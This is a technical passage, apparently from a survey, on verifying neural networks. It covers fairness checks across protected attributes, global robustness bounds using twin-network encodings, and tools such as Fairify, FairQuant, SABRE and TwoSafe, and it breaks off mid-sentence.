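A robustness verifier tries to prove that every point in a region gets the same class. To cover all pairs of people, the region would have to be the whole domain, and a classifier could pass only by giving everyone the same class. A fair hiring network may accept strong candidates and reject weak ones regardless of sex, so a fairness verifier has to compare two runs of the network for each person, changing only the person's sex.

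One way around this is to merge two copies of the network, one for each group, into a single larger network. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, ran α,β-CROWN on such a merged network, and it found a violation within seconds. But the verifier stops once it finds a violation, so it shows only that the network is not perfectly fair. They found violations in all 32 networks they tested, so a yes-or-no answer does little to distinguish fairer networks from less fair ones.

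### Fairify: a partition fixed in advance

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) describes a tool that gives the merged problem to Z3, an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The conditions are that two people have the same unprotected attributes, differ in the protected one, and get scores of opposite sign. Any solution is a concrete pair whose decisions differ, and if the solver proves that none exists, the network is fair.

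On the original networks, the solver settled only one of 25 within 30 hours. Fairify therefore makes the problem smaller in three steps:

1. It cuts every attribute with a wide range into pieces of a fixed maximum width, before any verification starts. This gave 510 cells for a bank's marketing data, 201 for German credit data and 16,000 for the Adult data set, which comes from the US census.
2. In each cell, it computes interval bounds for the units and removes those that are always off. It also asks the solver about individual units that the interval bounds leave unsettled. These removals do not change the network's output anywhere in the cell.
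3. If the solver still fails within 100 seconds, it removes units that stayed off in 1,000 simulated runs and have small values compared with the others. This can change the network's output, so a proof then holds only for the reduced network, which a developer could deploy in place of the original.

The 25 networks came from the data-science site Kaggle and from earlier research, and the largest had 300 hidden units. Given 30 minutes per network, Fairify found violations in 19 of them. With an hour and smaller cells, it found violations in three more, but it did not prove any of the 25 fair.

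Fairify did prove fairness in many cells. It proved one bank network fair in 354 of 510 cells and found a violation in each of the other 156. On the Adult data, it often got through fewer than 30 of the 16,000 cells before time ran out.

### FairQuant: cells cut on demand

FairQuant, a tool by Kim and colleagues, replaces the solver with linear bounds like those described earlier. It bounds the score in each cell separately for each group. If both ranges lie on the same side of 0, everyone in the cell gets the same decision as their counterpart, and FairQuant certifies the cell. If the ranges lie on opposite sides, every pair in the cell gets different decisions, and FairQuant marks the cell as falsified. Otherwise the cell is undecided, and FairQuant splits it in two by the slope-times-width rule, using the average of the two groups' slopes.

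The result gives the shares of the domain that are certified, falsified and undecided. The certified share is a proven lower bound on the share of possible people whom the network treats fairly.

FairQuant also uses random sampling, but only to decide when to stop cutting. After 15 cuts, a cell covers roughly 1/32,768 of the domain. From that depth on, the program draws up to ten random people from each undecided cell and changes their protected attribute. If any decision changes, no proof can cover the whole cell, so the program stops cutting it and counts all of it as undecided. It always stops after 20 cuts. A sampling mistake can't produce a false certificate, but stopping early leaves the fair parts of a cell uncertified.

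Kim and colleagues tested the 25 networks from Fairify and seven of their own, trained on Compas, a data set about reoffending. Both tools had 30 minutes per network. The table shows some of the results.

| Data and protected attribute | Inputs | Hidden units | Certified by Fairify | Certified by FairQuant | FairQuant's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, age | 16 | 18 | 69.41% | 96.44% | 0.4 s |
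| Bank, age | 16 | 124 | 0.98% | 90.75% | 19 s |
| Bank, age | 16 | 300 | 3.72% | 87.03% | 71 s |
| German credit, age | 20 | 9 | 2.98% | 58.44% | 7 s |
| German credit, age | 20 | 124 | 0% | 99.80% | 1 s |
| Adult, gender | 13 | 24 | 0.03% | 90.68% | 3 s |
| Adult, gender | 13 | 124 | 0.01% | 31.72% | 4 min |
| Adult, gender | 13 | 128 | 0% | 19.12% | 4 min |
| Compas, race | 6 | 10,000 | 0% (out of memory) | 97.59% | 101 s |

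FairQuant is clearly faster and certifies more, but the number of units is a poor predictor of how much it will certify. The three networks with 124 units all have five hidden layers, and their certified shares range from 31.72% to 99.80%. The highest share may not be a good sign, because that network may give nearly everyone the same answer. It is right about 69% of the time, and about 70% of the people in the German data are good credit risks.

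On Compas, FairQuant decided every cell for a network with 10,000 units, but this may not be a great advance in scale. Each violation it reports there accounts for 0.16% of the domain, which suggests that the domain contains only about 624 combinations of the other attributes. If so, running the network twice on each combination would give the exact answer without any bounds.

The falsified share was 0% for all 25 borrowed networks. The program stops cutting a deep cell as soon as it samples a violation, even if further cuts would prove the whole cell unfair, so 0% doesn't show that unfair regions are negligible. The results therefore give almost no upper limit on the fair share. For the Adult network with 128 units, it could be anywhere from 19% to nearly 100%.

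Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, criticise this kind of method for giving only lower bounds and for scaling poorly. They offer an alternative for classifiers that add up the outputs of many decision trees. Such a classifier, unlike a ReLU network, divides the input space into boxes and has a constant score in each, so a solver can look for pairs of boxes that contain violations. This gives both a lower and an upper bound on the share of inputs treated fairly, and the user can stop the program at any time.

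### A hiring network with sixty applicants

Kim and colleagues illustrate FairQuant with a small hiring network. Its score is

f = 0.2 · ReLU(2x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1.2x_3) − ReLU(−0.2x_1 + 0.7x_2 + 0.4x_3),

where x_1 is an interview score from 1 to 5, x_2 is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, and x_3 is the number of years of experience, from 0 to 5. The network accepts an applicant if the score is above 0. There are 60 possible applicants, who form 30 pairs that differ only in gender.

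Over the whole domain, the bounds put women's scores between −0.2 and 2.64 and men's between −0.8 and 2.368. Both ranges contain 0, so FairQuant has to split the domain. It compares the inputs by multiplying the upper bound on each one's slope by its width, which gives 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for the interview score and 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 for experience. It therefore splits the interview score into 1–3 and 4–5. When the interview score is 4–5, women score at least 1.49 and men at least 1.0, so the network accepts all of them. This certifies 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. The next split separates an interview score of 3 from 1–2 and certifies another six pairs, or 20%.

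Of the 30 pairs, all checked by hand, 24 (80%) are fair. In the other six, the network accepts the woman and rejects the man. Those six have an interview score of 1 and up to three years of experience, or a score of 2 and four or five years.

FairQuant uses its bounds only to compare signs, but they also limit how far changing gender can move the score. Kim and colleagues do not calculate this limit, so it is computed here from the bounds they print for the whole domain. A pair of people who differ only in gender is certain to be fair if either person's score is further from 0 than the limit, which gives a measure of how useful each limit is.

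| Method | Largest possible change | Pairs it proves fair |
|---|---|---|
| Separate range for each group | 3.44 | 0 of 30 |
| Symbolic bounds, subtracted | 1.24 | 15 of 30 |
| Range of slopes | 0.6 | 24 of 30 |
| Enumeration (the true maximum) | 0.6 | 24 of 30 |

The separate ranges allow a change of 2.64 − (−0.8) = 3.44, but this figure compares two applicants who differ in more than the protected attribute. The woman at the top of her range has an interview score of 5 and no experience, while the man at the bottom of his has an interview score of 1 and five years of experience.

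FairQuant first bounds the scores with formulas in x_1 and x_3, then turns the formulas into numbers. A woman's score is at most 0.528x_1 − 0.017x_3, and a man's is at least 0.578x_1 − 0.117x_3 − 0.793. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives −0.05x_1 + 0.1x_3 + 0.793, which is at most 1.24. The terms the two people share now mostly cancel, but this bound is still twice the true value because the relaxation encloses the second ReLU separately for the woman and the man.

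The range of slopes gives the exact answer. The first ReLU is always on, so gender adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 through it. Through the second, gender subtracts 0.7 when the unit is on and nothing when it is off. The slope therefore lies between −0.6 and 0.1, and since x_2 moves by 1, the score changes by at most 0.6. An applicant with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience scores 0.12 as a woman and −0.48 as a man, which reaches this limit. FairQuant already computes this slope range to choose where to cut, but does not use it to bound the change. The bound is exact here because the second unit is on for both people in many pairs, but it could be loose in a network where the effects of units partly cancel.

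Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, bound the change in the output directly by looking for the largest difference between the outputs for any two similar people in the domain. If "similar" means equal in everything except one protected attribute, this difference is S_i. They describe two copies of the network, one for each person, with linear conditions and on-off variables, which makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program. The solver can stop early and still return a valid upper bound. Their method handles networks with up to thousands of units. It also accepts measures of similarity learned from data, which let attributes correlated with the protected one change as well.

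### Shares of the domain and shares of people

Kim and colleagues count every possible combination of attributes equally, so a certified share of 90% does not mean that the network treats 90% of applicants fairly. The German credit domain contains over 435 trillion combinations, while the data set contains 1,000 people. Most combinations describe nobody, and real people are concentrated in a few regions of the domain.

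In the bank networks, changing a client's age seems to alter decisions less often for real clients than across the domain as a whole. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, repeatedly drew clients from the data and changed their ages. They saw no decision changes in four of the eight networks, although Kim and colleagues had found between 1,864 and 5,135 violations in each of these four. In the network with the lowest certified share, 83.65%, changing the age altered only 1.42% of the decisions.

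The share of people whose decisions stay the same can also be lower than the certified share of the domain. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) trained an ordinary network on the Compas data and tested it on people it had not seen. Changing race left 90.11% of the decisions unchanged, whereas Kim and colleagues certified 97 to 98% of the domain for their Compas networks. The networks are different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but people may well be concentrated where decisions are close to changing. On data about law students, changing gender left only 25.60% of an ordinary network's decisions unchanged.

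Kim and colleagues point out that one could weight each cell by the number of people in it. A cell's fairness would still be proven, but its weight would be estimated from data and could change when a bank enters a new market. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) addresses this by certifying fairness for every population within a certain distance of the observed one. With Fairify, one can more simply restrict the question to a chosen group, such as people in sales with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week. Certifying the whole domain would make all of this unnecessary, but no tool did so for any of the 25 trained networks.

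### Training a network to be fair

Zhang and Sun try to keep a network fair from the start instead of checking it after training. They begin with tiny random weights, for which fairness is easy to prove. Fairify certified six networks with such weights over their whole domains, in 2 to 38 minutes each. During training, Zhang and Sun's algorithm randomly replaces people's protected attributes, with a probability chosen so that the updates favour no group on average.

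Across nine combinations of data set and protected attribute, changing the attribute did not alter any of the trained networks' decisions about the people in the test data. Accuracy was about 0.7 percentage points lower on average than with ordinary training, and 4.8 points lower on Compas. With Benussi and colleagues' training method, between 83.5% and 99.2% of decisions stayed the same when the attribute changed, and accuracy on Compas was 55.95%, compared with 72.53% for ordinary training.

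Zhang and Sun describe their trained networks as provably fair over the whole domain, but their main theorem shows only that an updated network is fair in expectation. Consider the score wx + vs, where s is −1 or 1 for the two groups and v starts at 0. If the algorithm draws s at random for each person, the updates to v cancel on average, but they rarely cancel exactly for a finite group of people. If v is not exactly 0, anyone for whom wx is closer to 0 than v is would get a different decision if their group were changed. Such people may be so rare that none appear in the test data. Ruling them out would require verifying the trained network, but Zhang and Sun ran the verifier only on untrained networks.

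They also overstate how badly verification works on trained networks. They write that Fairify needed 178 minutes for 21 cells of one Adult network and falsified 15 of them. Biswas and Rajan report an average of 178 seconds per cell, and Fairify certified those 15 cells as fair.

A much simpler way to make S_i exactly 0 is to leave the protected attribute out of the network. Huang and colleagues did the equivalent by setting all weights on the attribute to 0 when they needed networks known to be fair. However, other attributes can then stand in for the missing one, as "husband" does for sex, and a network that uses them this way still satisfies the strict definition. Definitions that also let other attributes change address this problem better but are harder to satisfy. Zhao and colleagues note that if a continuous attribute may change even slightly, violations are inevitable wherever the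 decision boundary depends on it. They therefore count only decisions the classifier makes with enough confidence.

A developer can also repair a network after training. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, start from a list of people whom the network treats unfairly. They compute interval bounds that cover all versions of each person, and adjust the earlier layers to narrow these bounds. A solver then changes the last layer so that all versions of a person provably get the same decision. The guarantee covers only the people on the list. Over the whole input space, the reduction in unfairness was measured rather than proven, and averaged 93.16%, compared with 72.67% for the best earlier method.

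### Searching for violations

Huang and colleagues look for violations with concolic testing, which combines concrete runs with symbolic reasoning. Their program runs the network on one person and records which units are on and which are off. It then reverses one of these conditions and uses a solver to find an input that satisfies the new combination. It runs the network on that input and repeats the process. This reaches parts of the network that random sampling might miss. To search over all people at once, the program builds a double network whose two copies share the unprotected attributes. If it checks every possible combination without finding a violation, it has proved that the network is fair.

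The search started from individual people in the data and found violations in 23 of Fairify's 25 networks, while Fairify had found them in 19. The comparison favors the search, because Fairify stopped after 30 minutes and the search took ten hours on one bank network. Even after nearly 15 hours, the search also missed a violation that Fairify found in a network with ten hidden units.

The search is most useful for checking repairs. One network changed its decision for 9.33% of sampled people when the protected attribute was changed, and retraining with three existing methods lowered this rate to between 1.00% and 2.61%. Huang and colleagues still found violations in all three retrained networks. The search is much less effective at proving that a network is fair. Huang and colleagues made five networks fair by disconnecting the protected attribute, but the search proved only two of them fair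 within 30 minutes. These two had nine and ten hidden units, and the smaller one took almost the full 30 minutes.

*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the output moves as well as whether the decision changes. Its tool, HyFair, uses a mixed-integer program to maximise the difference between the outputs of two copies of the network, then searches at random around the input pairs it finds. HyFair found more violations than Fairify in 17 of 20 networks. For one network trained on the Adult dataset, it took half a second on average to find the first violation, compared with 82 seconds for Fairify.

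Akash and colleagues measure the size of an effect by dividing the probability scale into 20 bands of five percentage points and counting how many bands a person's result falls into as the protected attributes vary. In another Adult network, they found people whose results fell into 19 of the 20 bands. The probability for these people therefore varied by more than 85 percentage points, an empirical lower bound on the combined effect of the protected attributes.

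HyFair's certificates are less convincing. It reports in a table that changing only protected attributes never shifts the output of two bank networks by more than five percentage points. At least one of these certificates must be wrong, because for that network the same table lists violations found by Fairify whose results fall into four or more bands on average, which requires a change of more than ten points.

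## Bounding the difference between two copies of a network

Bounding S_i requires comparing two runs of the network, as a fairness check does, and how tight the bound is depends heavily on how the verifier compares them. In the hiring network, where the true maximum is 0.6, bounding each run separately gave a bound of 3.44, and subtracting symbolic bounds gave 1.24.

Separate bounds are loosest when the change in the input is small. If the score lies between L and U over the whole box, separate bounds limit the change in the score to U − L, whether the input moves across its full range or by a thousandth of it. Adding a variable at every unit for the difference between the two copies can avoid this.

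### Global robustness and the exact program

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, use a definition that dates from 2017. A score f is (δ, ε)-globally robust on a box X if

|f(x̂) − f(x)| ≤ ε for all x and x̂ in X with |x̂_j − x_j| ≤ δ for every input j.

The task is to find the smallest ε for a given δ. If we require x̂_j = x_j for every input except i and set δ to the length of input i's range, the smallest ε is S_i. This requirement only removes pairs of points, so any ε proven without it for the same δ is also a valid bound for a change to input i alone, though usually a loose one.

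The exact answer comes from a mixed-integer linear program, which Benussi and colleagues also used for fairness. For a unit whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the program has an output r and an on-off variable a that is 0 or 1, with the constraints

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These constraints force r = z when a = 1 and r = 0 when a = 0, so r always equals ReLU(z). The program contains them for both copies of the network and maximises f(x̂) − f(x). The objective needs no absolute value because swapping the two points reverses the sign of the difference.

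In the worst case, the running time doubles with each on-off variable, and adding a second copy of the network doubles the number of these variables. Wang and colleagues' solver took 74 seconds on a network with 32 hidden units and did not finish within 24 hours on one with 64. Reluplex, the verifier that introduced the two-copy encoding, took 8 hours for 16 units.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute their minimal margin with a mixed-integer program. To speed it up, they give the solver known dependencies between variables, which rule out many on-off combinations. They also run an attack that looks for a bad pair without starting from a given image, which gives the solver a good lower bound and guides its search. Together, these additions made their verifier 78.6 times faster. When they tested whether blackening a square could turn a "2" into a "3", the program alone still had a gap of 10.1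 after three hours, while the full method closed the gap. Their lower bounds were also 25.6 times as high as those from random sampling, so sampling had missed most of the effect.

Changing a single input creates dependencies of this kind. If input i increases and its weight into a first-layer unit is positive, that unit cannot switch from on to off, which rules out one of the four on-off combinations for the unit in the two copies.

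### A variable for each difference

Wang and colleagues' encoding describes the second copy by its distance from the first. If a unit's input is z in the first copy, it is z + Δz in the second. The weighted sums are easy to handle, because the constants cancel and Δz is the same weighted sum of the differences in the previous layer. The difference in the unit's output is

Δr = ReLU(z + Δz) − ReLU(z).

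The ReLU never decreases, and its slope is never more than 1. If Δz is positive, the output therefore rises by between 0 and Δz, and if Δz is negative, it falls by between 0 and |Δz|. In both cases, Δr lies between 0 and Δz, whatever the value of z.

On a graph of Δr against Δz, the possible points form two triangles that meet at the origin. A linear relaxation has to enclose both. If Δz lies between l ≤ 0 and u ≥ 0, with l and u not both 0, then

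l(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δr ≤ u(Δz − l)/(u − l).

The upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower line runs from (l, l) to (u, 0). The distance between the lines depends only on the range of the difference, so if δ shrinks, l and u shrink with it, and so does the error. With separate relaxations, the error depends on the range of z over the whole domain, which doesn't shrink with δ.

Wang and colleagues demonstrate this on the network

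f = ReLU(ReLU(x_1 + 0.5x_2) − ReLU(x_2 − 0.5x_1)),

with both inputs between −1 and 1 and δ = 0.1. The score can change by at most 0.2. If a verifier computes the first layer's ranges separately for each copy, every output lies between 0 and 1.5, and nothing records that the two copies are close together. The bound is then 1.5, and it would still be 1.5 if δ were a thousandth. With difference variables, each first-layer input changes by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, and so does each output. The score therefore changes by at most 0.3, and the two lines lower this to 0.275.

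### When only one input changes

Suppose input i moves from s to t while the other inputs stay fixed. We can assume t ≥ s, because swapping the two points only reverses the sign of the change in the score. A first-layer unit with weight w on input i then has Δz = w(t − s) exactly. The factor t − s is the same for every first-layer unit, and each difference has the sign of its weight.

This makes the relaxation tighter. If w is positive, then l = 0, and the two lines give the bounds Δr ≥ 0 and Δr ≤ Δz, which enclose one triangle containing only possible values. If w is negative, then u = 0, and only the other triangle remains. When every input can change, most first-layer differences can have either sign, so the verifier has to enclose both triangles or split into cases by sign.

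In the example, let x_1 rise by d, where d is at most 0.1. The first unit's input rises by d, so its output rises by between 0 and d. The second unit's input falls by 0.5d, so its output falls by between 0 and 0.5d. Subtracting the second change from the first shows that the score rises by between 0 and 1.5d. The bound is therefore 0.15, which is the exact maximum.

In this network, the second layer's difference has a known sign too. In general it doesn't, but knowing the signs of the first layer's differences still narrows its range. Suppose two first-layer outputs each rise by between 0 and 1, and a unit in the next layer doubles one and subtracts the other. The unit's input then changes by between −1 and 2. If each output could move by up to 1 in either direction, interval arithmetic would give a range from −3 to 3.

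Difference variables give much looser bounds when the input changes a lot. If x_1 rises from −1 to 1, its full range, then d = 2 and the same calculation gives a bound of 3. Separate interval bounds put the score between 0 and 1.5, so they limit the change to 1.5. The true S_1 is 1.25. A verifier for S_i should therefore keep the ranges of both copies as well as the differences. The differences help most once the verifier has split the range of input i into cells and compares old and new values that are close together.

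### Networks with thousands of units

To keep the programs small, Wang and colleagues solve them for two or three layers at a time, using the ranges from earlier layers as inputs. They relax most units and keep the exact on-off description for those where the relaxation is loosest. In their tests, every input could change by up to δ, which was 0.001 for networks that predict a car's fuel consumption and 2/255 for networks that classify handwritten digits. For the digit networks, the table shows the first of two reported outputs.

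| Network | Hidden units | Largest change known | Certified bound | Ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 8 | 0.0583 (exact) | 0.0657 | 1.13 | 0.3 s |
| Fuel | 32 | 0.0481 (exact) | 0.0673 | 1.40 | 5 s |
| Fuel | 64 | 0.0452 (attack) | 0.0731 | 1.62 | 50 s |
| Digits | 1,416 | 0.347 (attack) | 0.578 | 1.67 | 4.8 h |
| Digits | 3,872 | 0.453 (attack) | 0.874 | 1.93 | 3.3 h |
| Digits | 5,824 | 0.519 (attack) | 1.521 | 2.93 | 3.5 h |

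Wang and colleagues ran the attack, projected gradient descent, from every example in the data set. The certified bound covers every possible image, so part of the gap may come from larger changes at base points that the attack never tried.

They also used a certified bound to check a simulated car that follows another car. A network estimates the distance from a camera image, and the bound shows that changing every colour value by up to 2/255 can move the estimate by at most 0.0568. The network's own error was at most 0.0730 on the images they collected, which gives a total of 0.1298. The car stays safe as long as the total error is below 0.14, but they did not prove that the network's own error stays within 0.0730 on other images. In simulation, the car stayed safe with changes of up to 2/255, but about 17% of runs became unsafe when an attacker could change each value by up to 10/255.

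*A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training*, a follow-up by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), replaces the optimisation programs with linear bounds that a graphics processor can compute quickly. Their tool, GROCET, lowered the bound for the smallest digit network from 0.578 to 0.446 and took 0.3 hours instead of 4.8. For the largest network, it lowered the bound only from 1.521 to 1.412.

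The bounds became useless on deeper networks for small colour images. With δ = 0.001, GROCET certified bounds of 261 for a network with 6,352 units and 848 for one with 10,816 units, while the attack found changes of 0.817 and 1.136. The larger cause is probably the number of layers, since each layer's error widens the ranges for the next. A smaller one may be that GROCET propagates only differences, so its bound doesn't depend on the network's constants or the size of the input box, and it has to allow for combinations of active units that no input can produce. The earlier method does use the units' ranges, but its bounds were even higher, at 291 and 1,287.

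GROCET can also add the bound to the training objective as a penalty. For the larger colour network, the penalty lowered the bound from 848 to 55.8, but accuracy on new images fell from 75.6% to 69.4%. The new bound is still about fifty times the change that the attack found in the original network.

### RaVeN and SABRE

RaVeN, a verifier from 2024, tightens the difference relaxation by also considering the unit's state in each copy. Fukuda and colleagues describe its rules. If the unit is off in both copies, the output difference Δr is 0. If it is on in both, Δr equals the input difference Δz. If it is on in the first copy and off in the second, Δr is −z. RaVeN needs a relaxation only when the state is uncertain in at least one copy.

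RaVeN computes its bounds once, but Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, adds branch and bound. Most verifiers split on whether a unit is on or off, but SABRE splits on whether the unit's Δz is positive or negative. Each half then needs only one of the two triangles. When the range of Δz is symmetric around 0, the triangles together have half the area of the region between the two lines, so splitting halves that area.

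On a tiny network, splitting on whether one unit was on or off bounded the change in output between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on the sign of that unit's difference between the two copies raised the lower bound to −0.067. SABRE chooses which unit to split by estimating how much each split would tighten the final bound, using quantities it has already computed.

However, these splits never make the relaxation exact, because Δr can be anything from 0 to Δz even when Δz is known to be positive. SABRE is therefore incomplete, unlike a verifier that splits on every unit's state in both copies. GROCET already split on the sign of differences in 2022, but Fukuda and colleagues do not include it in their comparison.

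SABRE was tested on 817 problems. It runs RaVeN first and splits only if RaVeN fails, so the table counts the additional problems that splitting solved. The last column gives the better result from two versions that split on the state of single units.

| Problems | Units | Total | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting single units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
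| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| Small colour images (CIFAR) | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

On ACAS Xu, SABRE's splitting more than doubled the number of solved problems, but 121 of the 230 were still unsolved after seven minutes each. Across all five sets, RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 problems, or 39%.

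Only the ACAS Xu problems are global in the sense used for S_i, because they cover the networks' normal operating range. For the image networks, both points must lie in a box around one given image, at most 12/256 from it in each pixel. This box is much smaller than the set of all images, but most of the problems were still too hard to solve.

SABRE did worse than single-unit splitting on CIFAR, mainly when the two images were very close. When each value could differ by at most 1/256, SABRE solved 5 problems and each single-unit method solved 16. At 3/256, SABRE solved 8, against 4. When the differences are small, their sign matters less than the state of the units. Fukuda and colleagues add that the CIFAR network has many more unstable units than the other networks, so each split improves the bound only slightly.

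One of their experiments comes closer to changing a single input. On 45 problems, they let only some of the inputs, chosen at random, differ between the two copies.

| Inputs that can differ | Solved by SABRE | Solved by splitting single units | Average number of unstable units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 41 | 40 | 17 |
| 25% | 40 | 28 | 36 |
| 50% | 35 | 20 | 83 |
| 100% | 24 | 17 | 406 |

The problems become much easier when fewer inputs can change. When only 12.5% can change, the choice of split hardly affects how many problems a verifier solves, but SABRE still needed about half as many subproblems, an average of 16.6 against 31.6. The 12.5% probably means 98 of the digit network's 784 input pixels, because the counts of unstable units are out of 2,068, the total for two copies of that 1,034-unit network.

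The problems should be easier still if only one input changes, and only slightly. SABRE's splits could then help only in deeper layers, because the signs in the first layer are already known. None of these tests varies one input across its whole range, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would bound S_i itself.

### Comparing only confident predictions

Ruling out a change of class does not require a bound on the change in score. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) verify a condition on classes directly. An earlier definition requires that no small change can turn a confident prediction into a different class. They found this too strict because networks that seem secure can fail it. They require only that two nearby inputs get the same class if the network is confident about both.

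Suppose that there are two classes with a threshold of 0, and that a prediction counts as confident when its score is at least c from 0. Proving that the score changes by less than c is enough to satisfy the earlier definition. The new definition requires only a proof that the score changes by less than 2c, because a violation would have to move the score from c to −c. A certified bound can therefore be twice as loose and still be useful. Smith and colleagues' "confident misclassification" also requires both predictions to be confident. The new definition is weaker and suits systems in which a person reviews the uncertain cases.

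Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, represents sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points formed by adding fixed vectors to a central point, with each vector multiplied by any coefficient between −1 and 1. Taking weighted sums of inputs turns one zonotope exactly into another. TwoSafe carries three zonotopes through the network, one for each copy and one for the difference. All three share the same coefficients, so TwoSafe tracks which values in one copy go with which values in the other. Without shared coefficients, the bound on the difference would be no tighter than the one obtained by subtracting the copies' separate bounds.

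TwoSafe handled networks with up to 561 inputs, including some with layers of up to 500 ReLUs and some with six layers of 50. The previous verifier for this kind of property reached 15 ReLUs. In 2022, Wang and colleagues bounded networks with thousands of units, but their limit on the score doesn't take the network's confidence into account. Athavale and colleagues also checked the core of their soundness proof with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. This makes a mistake in the theory unlikely, although the code could still contain errors.

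### E-Globe and a different meaning of "global"

*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) uses "global" in a different sense. Its verifier works on a local problem, searching for the lowest margin in the neighbourhood of one image. It stops when its upper and lower bounds on that margin are within a chosen ε of each other. The result is "global" in that it is close to the lowest margin anywhere in the neighbourhood, not just to the lowest one near where a search ended.

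E-Globe gets its certified bounds from β-CROWN, part of the α,β-CROWN verifier, and adds a new search method. The search writes each unit's input as z = p − q, with p and q at least 0 and p·q = 0. At least one of p and q must then be 0, so p is exactly ReLU(z). A nonlinear optimiser can handle these constraints without on-off variables, and any solution that satisfies them corresponds to a real run of the network. In practice, the solver allows p·q to be slightly above 0, which Li and colleagues say changes the result by less than 0.00001.

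On 100 colour images with changes of up to 0.03, E-Globe's search came within 0.003 of the true minimum on average, while projected gradient descent was off by 0.204. But projected gradient descent took only 0.002 seconds per image, so one could restart it thousands of times in the 30 seconds that E-Globe sometimes needed. On problems with more than about 120 unstable units, exact mixed-integer programs were typically about a hundred times slower than E-Globe's search, and many reached the time limit of 2,500 seconds.

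Li and colleagues also compare the search with certified bounds. On ten digits with changes of up to 0.1, the search's average error was 0.43, against 35.53 for α-CROWN, a linear relaxation. The two numbers measure different things, because only α-CROWN gives a proof. The result suggests most of the gap came from the relaxation. To prove a network safe, E-Globe still has to raise the certified bound by splitting, and Li and colleagues show how this closes the gap on one difficult image.

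The equations for p and q would work equally well for two copies of a network. This kind of search could raise the empirical lower bound on S_i, particularly where gradient steps get stuck.

### Training a classifier to stay within a limit

One can also fix a limit on S_i in advance and train a classifier to respect it, instead of measuring S_i after training. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) call this the stability property in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*. It requires that the scores of any two inputs that differ only in feature i differ by at most a constant c, that is, S_i ≤ c.

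They apply it to features that an attacker can change cheaply. A spammer can easily change how many tweets an account posts, but gaining followers costs money. If features like the tweet count have only a limited effect on the score, changing one of them is less likely to get the account past the detector.

The classifiers are sets of rules, not neural networks. Each input's score is the sum of the values of the rules that apply to it. For example, one rule in a detector of websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency lowers the score by 1.99 if the site doesn't use WebAssembly, a technology for fast computation, and runs at most one background task. The score depends only on which conditions are satisfied, so a program with on-off variables for two inputs can check the property exactly. Conditions on unchanged features have the same value for both inputs.

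Training alternates between improving accuracy and repairing violations:

1. Add a small decision tree to the classifier, written as rules.
2. Search for a pair of inputs that breaks the limit. If there is none, return to step 1 or stop.
3. Add a constraint on the rules' values that rules out this violation, retrain the classifier under all constraints so far, and return to step 2.

The loop might fail to find a classifier, but any classifier it returns satisfies the property. The table compares these classifiers with ordinary boosted decision trees.

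| Task | Features with a limit | Limit c | Accuracy without limit | Accuracy with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining websites | 7 of 7 | 0.1 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Spam accounts | 8 of 15 | 8 | 92.2% | 91.8% |
| Spam links | 4 of 25 | 8 | 98.7% | 95.0% |

For spam links, the share of spam that the classifier caught fell from 99.0% to 92.9%. The limit may not have caused the whole loss, because another classifier that Chen and colleagues trained for a different property also satisfied the limit, with 95.9% accuracy. Training took a median of 25 minutes for mining websites, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, compared with one minute for ordinary trees.

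A small S_j may only mean that all of a classifier's scores are small, which is why Smith and colleagues used percentiles. This seems true of the mining detector. Its seven features can each move the score by at most 0.1, so all its scores lie within 0.7 of each other. Since the detector assigns some sites to each class, no score can be above 0.7, which corresponds to a probability of 67% under the usual logistic function.

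The limit of 8, by contrast, is too loose. A probability of 98% corresponds to a score of 3.9, and a fall of 8 would take the score to −4.1, a probability of less than 2%. The stability property alone would therefore allow a spammer to go from almost certain detection to almost certain acceptance by altering one easily changed feature.

Chen and colleagues' high-confidence property directly constrains the classifier's decision. If the classifier gives an input at least a 98% probability of being malicious, changing cheap features can't make it classify that input as benign. The mining detector satisfies this trivially, because it gives no input a probability that high. In the two spam tasks, the attacker may change any one cheap feature. The spam account classifier trained for this property was 91.6% accurate, compared with 91.8% for the one trained with the stability limit. Enforcing all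 five properties that Chen and colleagues chose for spam accounts lowered the share of spammers caught from 87.0% to 81.6% and raised the share of legitimate accounts flagged by 0.1 percentage points.

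## Bounding the slope with respect to one input

Difference variables work best when the old and new values of an input are close together. As they get closer, the change in the score divided by the change in the input approaches a slope, which a verifier can bound with a single copy of the network. In the hiring network, the range of slopes gave the exact answer.

### From a slope to a change

Suppose input i moves from s to t while the other inputs stay fixed, and the score's slope in that direction never exceeds K in size along the way. The change in a smooth score is the integral of its slope, so

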